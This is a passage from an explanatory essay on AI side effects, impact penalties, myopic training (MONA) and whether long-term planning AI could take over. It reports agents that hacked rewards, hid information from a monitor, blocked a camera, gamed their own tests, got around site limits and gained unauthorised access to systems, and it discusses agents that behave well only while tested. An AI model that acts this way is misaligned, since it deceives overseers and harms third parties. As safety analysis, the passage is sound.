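Here R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. If the model has ten states and breaking a vase makes four of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4.

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty is

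Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a. The agent divides this total by its overall ability to achieve the goals, so that only the relative change matters. The auxiliary goals can be random. In Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, because damage that obstructs one goal usually obstructs many others. The penalty also covers increases in ability. Otherwise an agent could disable its off-switch free of charge, since an agent that can't be switched off can achieve more.

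### Delayed effects and simulated inaction

Comparing one step at a time misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. It breaks a few steps later, but by then it would break whether or not the agent acted, so the comparison shows no difference and the agent receives no penalty for the damage.

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. One auxiliary goal gives the agent 1 point for every step it stays on. With their γ of 0.996, that goal is worth 250 points if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step first. The one-step comparison therefore penalizes the agent by 1 point for disabling the switch now, even though doing so is worth 250 points compared with shutting down.

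An *inaction rollout* corrects this. The agent uses its world model to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing, simulates doing nothing from the start, and compares the results. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent incurs the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

How far ahead this works depends on how the agent compares the simulations. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later moment, nine steps ahead in their experiments, which would be too early to show the server failing at step 40. Krakovna and colleagues average the difference over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step. For permanent damage that begins k steps after the action, the weights on the affected steps add up to γᵏ. An agent would receive 67% of the full penalty for damage at step 40 if γ were 0.99, but only 1.5% if γ were 0.9.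 Unless the designers give the penalty its own discount factor, an agent that heavily discounts future rewards will also heavily discount future side effects.

Long rollouts take fairly little compute, because each one follows a single course of action and doubling its length roughly doubles the compute. Accuracy is the bigger problem, since prediction errors accumulate over a rollout as they do in any step-by-step forecast.

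Rollouts can also penalize an agent for a harm without giving it any reason to prevent the harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Once the door is open, though, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Comparing with inaction from the start of the task solves this, because the vase stays intact in that comparison and the agent therefore has a reason to protect it.

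The 2020 paper uses that baseline in a method based on *future tasks*, in which side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore gets extra reward for remaining able to complete other tasks, such as putting flowers in a vase, which it couldn't do if the vase were broken. The baseline is a hypothetical second agent that has done nothing so far. If a future task would take the real agent n steps and the idle one m steps, the reward for it is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent loses reward by making tasks harder than they would have been but gains none by making them easier, so it has no reason to save the sushi for later.

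### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested several agent designs in five small grid worlds. An agent failed if it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a pacing person, disabled its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocked a pallet on its way to someone.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
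| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, no rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, rollouts, only losses penalised | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, rollouts, all changes penalised | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch is the test in which delay matters, and the last three rows suggest that an agent needs both rollouts and a penalty on gains in ability to pass it. But the delay was only two steps, in episodes of at most 20, and the agents that used rollouts had perfect models of their worlds. The result supports the reasoning behind rollouts but doesn't show that they would work over long periods or with a learned model.

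The future-task method reduced side effects in experiments, but those experiments didn't test delayed effects, and the open-door example is a theoretical argument. An exact version of the method eliminated side effects in the three smaller worlds but ran out of memory in the largest, a puzzle with three boxes. An approximate version that used a neural network cut side effects by 65% to 88%, depending on the world. It did worst on the three-box puzzle, where it caused about one side effect per episode instead of three. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that attainable utility preservation also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules.

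### Objections to impact penalties

The most basic objection is that many effects are harmless or welcome. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, since a large one shuts the plant down and a small one permits the toxic reaction. Attainable utility preservation partly answers this objection, because designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about. But choosing those goals requires them to specify much of what the penalty was meant to let them leave unspecified.

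Doing nothing is also a poor safety standard for some tasks. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing leads to a crash, and almost any damage looks minor compared with that. Rollouts have the same problem, because an agent that has just jumped can't plan its landing in a simulation where it does nothing after take-off. Lindner and colleagues suggest that rollouts follow the agent's actual policy instead.

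Offsetting is harder to settle because it is sometimes desirable. An agent should close a door it opened, but it shouldn't put the vase it rescued back on the belt. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, such as every state with an intact vase. Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved. They objected that this approach doesn't suit tasks with no clear end, that a large enough reward for those states could lead the agent to ignore their side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

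Researchers also disagree about how to set the penalty's size. Turner and colleagues thought designers could start with a large penalty and reduce it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good values can be very narrow, so a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a system that adjusts the penalty automatically, increasing it after each observed harm, but the system can respond to a delayed harm only once that harm is detected.

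The objection most relevant to coarse planning is that a penalty can only cover differences that the agent's model records. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, whose state stays the same if the model records only that the fan is on, but keeps changing if the model records the position of the blades. Too much detail can also be a problem, because small disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather. An agent that merely moves around will eventually change where it rains. With a fine enough description of the world, almost every action has a large impact, and a cautious agent will do nothing.

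Lindner and colleagues cite earlier advice to avoid very fine features for this reason. A system that forecasts online sales should predict total demand rather than model every customer. But they don't think coarser features fully solve the problem, because chaotic changes can be large enough to affect those too, and an advanced system might refine its features to improve its predictions. Another option is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of comparing two individual simulations. An agent's walk across a room, for example, may change next month's weather without changing the probability of a storm.

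So even supporters of impact penalties have reason not to want detail everywhere. Their argument requires detail only about the features in which harm would appear, and some abstraction methods try to guarantee that a simplified model keeps those features.

### Side effects of language-model agents

In 2026, AI developers reported side effects outside simulations, caused by agents built on language models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites and servers:

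- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted;
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that in one of these cases Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

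Tests of hacking ability, in which the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, revealed more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Such incidents seem to be much rarer in other settings. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no other incidents as severe.

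These incidents fit the original worry about narrow objectives well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents reported in July and August partly to security lapses and partly to two problems with the models. One of these is "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which is much the same problem the robot has when it knocks over the vase.

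But most of these cases involve immediate effects rather than remote ones. The model submitted the form, ran the command or got past the restriction during the run, when the reason not to do so already existed. A more detailed forecast of the following year would not have helped. In the four cases of unauthorised access, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, so Claude was mistaken about its current situation. The incidents are good evidence that agents can disregard what lies outside their task, but little evidence that agents need to predict distant harm in detail.

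Remote incidents may be missing partly because of how companies look for them. Anthropic's search relied on transcripts, which end when the run does and so can't show harm that takes six months to develop. The lack of remote cases is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare. To measure them, researchers would have to return to systems months after an agent had used them and compare them with similar systems that no agent had used.

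## The case for keeping AI systems from optimising far ahead

Impact penalties make an agent look further ahead so that it accounts for the harm it might do, but some researchers think the safest agent is one whose choices don't depend on the distant future at all. They argue that an agent with goals for next year has a reason to interfere with anyone who might change how that year turns out. An agent without such goals might still be able to predict next year in detail, but it would have no reason to try to influence it.

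### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), want the law to prohibit the most dangerous *long-term planning agents*. These agents choose actions by how well they expect those actions to serve a goal over a long period. The main examples are reinforcement-learning agents that maximise reward far into the future, and Cohen and colleagues see a particular risk in those that plan much better than people do.

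The argument starts with an agent that maximises its reward and people who may at some point withhold that reward. Because those people are an obstacle, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their ability to intervene if it gets the opportunity. The same applies to a long-term planner with any other goal that people might interrupt, although the theorems on patience and shutdown hold only under particular assumptions.

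Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal this dangerous tendency. Suppose an agent knows that it is being tested. It could gain 1 unit of reward by misbehaving, but its developers would then switch it off, and it would lose the chance to collect 100 units a hundred steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.003 to the agent, so it misbehaves and the developers catch it. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 37, so it behaves perfectly until the test is over and passes, even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

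A more realistic test doesn't solve the problem, because a test can't show what an agent would do with a real opportunity to escape control unless the agent has one, and giving it one is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore want regulators to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test.

Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. The ban would apply to building the agents as well as releasing them, which makes sense if tests before release can't be trusted.

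A regulator would still need a way to recognise these agents, and an agent's goals aren't visible from outside. *Position* (2025), another paper on regulating AI agents, proposes judging agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which are easier to observe. But an agent can carry out a long sequence of actions without having a distant goal, and one that does have a distant goal might do lasting damage with a single command.

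### How MONA removes the incentive

If developers can't build long-term planning agents, they need another way to get useful work out of AI over long periods. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that might provide one, called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

The method is designed to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent succeeds only by combining two or more steps. For example, it might disable a sensor so that it can later exploit the gap in monitoring.

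The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, which works only if someone notices. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people always will, citing a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that leads to a win is good even if people don't understand it. In most other settings, a baffling plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and an overseer may not be able to tell which.

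Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + (expected discounted total of all later rewards)

Training credits earlier actions for later rewards. If a reward at step nine depended on something the agent did at step two, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that action.

*Myopic optimisation* trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, so the agent maximises

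r(s, a)

This is equivalent to setting γ to 0. It removes the incentive to prepare a hack, but also the incentive to prepare anything useful. MONA restores some foresight by adding a second reward:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the *approval reward*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

Suppose the coffee robot can either go to the kitchen or tamper with the counter that records its deliveries. Neither action brings a reward now. Going to the kitchen leads to a reward of 10 at the next step, while tampering leads to 20 because the delivery then counts twice. The overseer gives 8 for going to the kitchen and 0 for touching the counter, because touching it doesn't seem to help anyone get coffee.

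| Action | Ordinary objective, γ = 0.99 | Myopic objective | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 9.9 | 0 | 8 |
| Tamper with the counter | 19.8 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent learns to tamper, the MONA agent goes to the kitchen, and the myopic agent has no reason to do either. Tampering earns no approval because the overseer sees no use in it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick.

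The overseer has to base approval on a forecast of what an action will lead to. If the overseer waited to see the results, tampering would earn approval because it had raised the robot's score. This requirement rules out several automatic methods of scoring an agent's individual steps, since they rate a step by what happened after it.

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. When a MONA agent acts at step i, it has control incentives on the state, immediate reward and approval at step i, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives on the states and rewards at every step from i to the end of the episode. The result follows because later rewards don't appear in what the MONA agent maximises.

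The agent still has a problematic incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. But it has no incentive to use one step to prepare for winning approval at a later one.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods used the same rewards in each environment, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

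In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote code and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the code passed. Over ten training runs, the ordinary agents learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. They earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent tried this hack during training, but only the ordinary agents learned to rely on it.

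That set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer". They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

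The ordinary agents scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet their penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had learned to pass the information on in a form the monitor did not detect. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply. MONA agents scored about as high as an agent can without using nationality, and the change did not affect their performance.

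But the monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, has more steps. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Without discounting, a second box is therefore worth up to 100 extra steps, which is more than the 50-step limit on an episode. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent went from doing the task properly to blocking the camera.

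The researchers also added random noise to make the approval less accurate. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. The approval was based on a policy that already behaved as intended, which a real overseer may not have.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried a seemingly sensible method of approval, and reward hacking returned. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval for the rewrite. The agent being trained still got no credit for its own later steps, but it learned to influence the frozen model's decisions through what it wrote.

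The researchers describe a range of approval methods, from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves actions that would help. This is very restrictive, since the overseer has to know how to do the whole task. They expect a slightly looser method to be best in many cases, in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on from there. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might spot a hidden hack and bet on its success, and the overseer would then reward it without understanding why. Simulating what would follow the action is less safe still. If the overseer plays out the full episode in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

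In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Heath began to test this range. Heath used data DeepMind had released to confirm the original contrast for agents trained with a neural network, then replaced the exact approval with approval from models trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour.

| Training method | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
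|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because the agent in that run had less than 0.2% of the original training and usually failed the task. An agent that can't yet push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera. Heath attributes the low score to insufficient training, which fits the numbers. Whether learned approval would stay safe over a million steps is still unknown, and any large-scale use of MONA would probably depend on it.

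### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can also flatter its users in one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, as long as designers make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. The more capable the agent, the more harm it could do in one step, so the steps may have to become very short.

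Designers can also choose a middle course, in which the agent optimises over the next few steps and the overseer's approval covers everything after that. This has the same structure as planning up to a cut-off and adding a summary value, except that the overseer provides the summary. It allows more useful planning but also more hacking. Rewards beyond the cut-off also still have some influence on the agent's behaviour in those next few steps.

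The method also gives up good strategies that nobody understands. AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA agents could still outperform people, because recognising a good step is easier than coming up with one.

Removing an incentive from training also does not guarantee that the trained system has no long-range goals. It might have acquired them from earlier training, or from a character its developers gave it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Richard Ngo had already questioned myopic training, partly because a model might learn to optimise on its own. MONA shortens the span over which the system is trained to one step, but the system's goals may still extend further. The Q-learning agents that gave up points to benefit the next day's agent are a small example of a method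 failing to make agents as short-sighted as its designers intended.

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA mainly as preparation for far more capable systems. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could probably still detect and correct. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

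### Whether short-sighted training can compete

A safe method does little good if nobody adopts it. Customers want agents that can take on long projects, so a company that trains its agents myopically might lose business to one that doesn't. How serious this objection is depends partly on what long tasks require.

Agents can do much longer tasks than they could when MONA appeared. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in METR's November update, recent models such as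 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Time horizons have also grown quickly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates.

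Agents do less well on companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the companies' internal data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is much shorter, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

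Task length does not show how far ahead training rewards an agent, and developers publish little about this, but there is some indirect evidence. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm. This suggests that most rewards arrive by the end of a task. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a week's work in a day or two. If so, competition has so far favoured training agents on results hours or days ahead, which is much further than MONA's single step but far short of the years that worry Cohen and colleagues.

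Training AI systems to optimise much further ahead would be slow. An agent that works for six months before earning a reward provides two training examples a year, unless developers can run many copies at once or simulate the six months. The benefit may also be small if long-range strategy helps as little as some researchers believe.

Long tasks don't obviously require long-range goals. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because the work is easy to divide. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs a good memory for this, but it doesn't need a goal beyond the next repair. Myopic training limits how far ahead rewards count, not how much the agent can remember. For example, training language models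 to predict the next word also teaches them to write coherent paragraphs.

### Building long tasks from short steps

Supporters of short-sighted training can therefore reply that developers can build long tasks from short steps and have an overseer approve each one. The coffee robot's week consists of errands. An overseer could judge each errand by whether it seems likely to help with the rest of the week, so developers would not have to train the robot on how the week turned out.

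Checking steps while an agent works can also improve its results. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes ten in a row about 11% of the time. If someone catches every failure and the agent retries the failed step, it finishes all ten after an average of 12.5 attempts. A company could check steps this way without approving them during training, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, though not MONA training. OpenAI's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

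Approval is harder to provide during training. A 40-hour task contains 160 quarter-hour steps, and each needs a judgement, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can use a single score at the end. People couldn't make that many judgements over thousands of training runs, so most of the approval would have to come from other AI models, and Heath has only preliminary results for that arrangement.

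The loss in performance would also vary between kinds of work. It should be largest where software can reliably check the final result, because outcomes are then a better guide than anyone's forecast. Coding and mathematics are the clearest cases, and they are also where companies have made the most progress with ordinary training. Where success is a matter of judgement, there may be no trustworthy outcome to train on, so training on approval would lose less. Models are still weak at such work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none good enough to use, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came close. In the programming experiment, the MONA agents wrote better code while earning less reward, which suggests that myopic training can produce better work when the measured outcome is flawed.

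None of MONA's tests involved tasks that take people hours or days, so there is no direct evidence about how well it would compete on them. The hardest cases are likely to be projects whose best early steps look wasteful, such as rewriting a working program to make it easier to extend next year. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its reasons before the overseer decides, but training would then also reward explanations that are merely persuasive.

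A company would also have to be careful about how it trains the overseer. Suppose it scores an overseer model by how many finished projects succeed and trains the model to raise that score. The overseer then has an incentive to approve whatever leads to high scores months later, including steps that interfere with the scoring. The agent it oversees would still be short-sighted, but the two together could behave like a long-term planner.

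## The argument that the distant future is too unpredictable to exploit

A ban on long-term planning agents matters most if planning years ahead would give an AI system a decisive advantage over people. Some computer scientists doubt that it would, because they think the world is so hard to predict over long periods that a brilliant planner might do little better than a sensible person with a few rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman defended this view in detail in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022).

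### The argument step by step

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman respond to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own could overpower humanity. For the sake of argument, they accept that AI will far outperform today's people in many fields, and that developers may build systems that can carry out strategies lasting years. But they think the fear also depends on the stronger assumption that in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

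In this argument, a short-term goal is one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a design for a bridge. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until its results are known.

Forecasts become less certain as they reach further ahead. At first, making the best possible forecast also takes more skill and data. But large social systems contain many people who react to one another, so small differences can grow until they change the outcome. Barak and Edelman call such systems chaotic, in a loose sense. Beyond some horizon, even the best forecaster can't beat a simple baseline that anyone can use, such as the long-run average. In weather forecasting, for example, large computer models are most useful for forecasts of days to weeks, and their advantage over simpler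 methods then fades.

If the distant future is too unpredictable to exploit, superior intelligence helps most with planning over medium time spans, where people would have plenty of help from short-term AI. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between long-term AI and humans aided by short-term AI. The long-term AI's only extra advantage would be its long-range strategy, which would be of little use because the distant future is so hard to predict.

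Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train systems on long tasks. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end. It will get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time, so it will rarely receive a reward to learn from on the longer task. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives. Reinforcement learning has since become far more successful, but training on results that take years to arrive remains impractical.

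### What a tenfold better measurement buys

A simple case shows how little extra precision can help. Suppose a company forecasts a rival's sales with an initial error of 1%, and the error doubles every month. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 64%, it lasts six months. In general, an initial error e that doubles every interval T reaches a limit L after a time

t = T × log₂(L / e)

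Measuring ten times more accurately divides the initial error e by ten, which lengthens the forecast by T × log₂10, or about 3.3 intervals. With an initial error of 0.1%, the forecast lasts 9.3 months, and with 0.01% it lasts 12.6. To forecast ten years ahead, the company would need an initial error of about 5 parts in 10³⁷.

The conclusion depends heavily on the doubling time. If the error doubled every two years instead, a tenfold improvement would extend the forecast horizon by 6.6 years. Barak and Edelman don't estimate the doubling time for companies or countries, and they describe their graph of skill against horizon as a cartoon. Some facts about the distant future are also easy to forecast, such as roughly how many 40-year-olds a country will have in ten years. And a few extra months can be valuable, since a company that sees a shortage coming nine months ahead can buy up supplies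 before a rival that sees it six months ahead.

### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI in its big decisions. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and may suggest some, but it has to explain how each would improve something people can measure. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People then make the decision and check the results.

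Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive that chooses a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and succeeds only if the company keeps following it. They compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of a vast tree of possible moves and replies. The company's board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because unpredictable events make long chains of moves and countermoves much less useful. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition about business, but they saw no sign of one in deep learning as of 2022.

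The comparison underrates the AI chief executive. Human chief executives usually set a direction and revise it as events unfold, rather than follow a fixed ten-year plan that nobody understands. An AI could do the same while reading every report and working around the clock.

### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman argue that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence, citing data from Dal Bó and colleagues on how Swedish men in different occupations scored on army entrance tests.

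| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

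Proponents argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on intelligence tests, about three standard deviations above average. Companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

These data only weakly support the claim, because they record who gets each job, not how well they do it. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, even though the largest companies probably make the most far-reaching decisions.

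A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* also pointed out that if a job requires anything besides intelligence, selecting for the other qualities lowers the average intelligence score of the people hired. Suppose companies hired from the top one in a thousand people on the total of 16 unrelated and equally important traits, one of them cognitive skill. If each trait followed a bell curve, their hires would average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on cognitive skill. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies, even though in this example every extra point of skill helps. Scores from people also can't show what a system far outside the human range could achieve. Edelman later agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

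### Winning without a detailed forecast

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory. A chaotic system settles into a stable pattern of fluctuations, regardless of its starting point, only if it stays within fixed bounds. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries and are still far from their physical limits, so Kosoy thinks AI has ample room for an advantage in long-term planning. Barak replied that such growth is the predictable part of the future, which a simple model captures best, and that complex strategies handle the remaining noise worse than simple ones.

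Barak's reply is plausible as a claim about forecasting, but an agent can benefit from a trend without forecasting the details. A company that can't tell which product will sell in five years can still save money, hire able people and revise its plans every month. General resources like these are useful in many possible futures. A planner that starts with an outline and fills in the details later could use the same approach, so chaos rules out fewer strategies than Barak and Edelman's chess comparison suggests.

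Small advantages can also compound. If one company grows 1% a month faster than another of the same size, it will be 3.3 times as large after ten years, even if it never plans more than a month ahead. A commenter on LessWrong similarly suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would use simple, short plans, such as breaking into computer networks. Another reader argued that such a system needs only one winning strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none of its strategies would work.

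Barak and Edelman reply that skill at monthly decisions or at hacking is short-term skill, and that humans would have AI with the same skill on their side. For instance, they expect such AI to help people build software with mathematically proven security. Their reply therefore depends heavily on whether the short-term systems stay on the human side.

### How short-term systems could acquire long-term aims

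Another commenter on LessWrong described two ways they might not. Suppose a company trains an AI programmer on how well its code seems to work in the first hour, and the AI learns to hide faults from the logs. The company discovers this a month later and trains the AI against it. The AI may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them for longer than a month. In the second case, the attempt to correct a short-term system has given it a longer-term goal.

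The other route needs no such correction. A system that already had a long-term goal would have a reason to score well in training, because doing so would keep training from changing that goal. Many long-term goals would therefore produce the same good behaviour as the intended short-term one.

Barak and Edelman argued that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is connected with the training objective. For example, they don't expect an AI that writes code, and also writes the tests for its own future code, to plant faulty tests that would raise its later scores, because its training rewards each task separately, as myopic optimisation does. The second route could provide such a connection, since pursuing almost any distant goal can include doing well in training.

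Edelman found that story speculative but plausible, and replied that it would have to happen extremely consistently to undermine the essay's argument. If some powerful systems kept their short-term goals, people could still use those systems. The commenter agreed that this would make the situation much better, but doubted that developers could reliably tell which systems had kept their short-term goals.

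### AI forecasters in 2026

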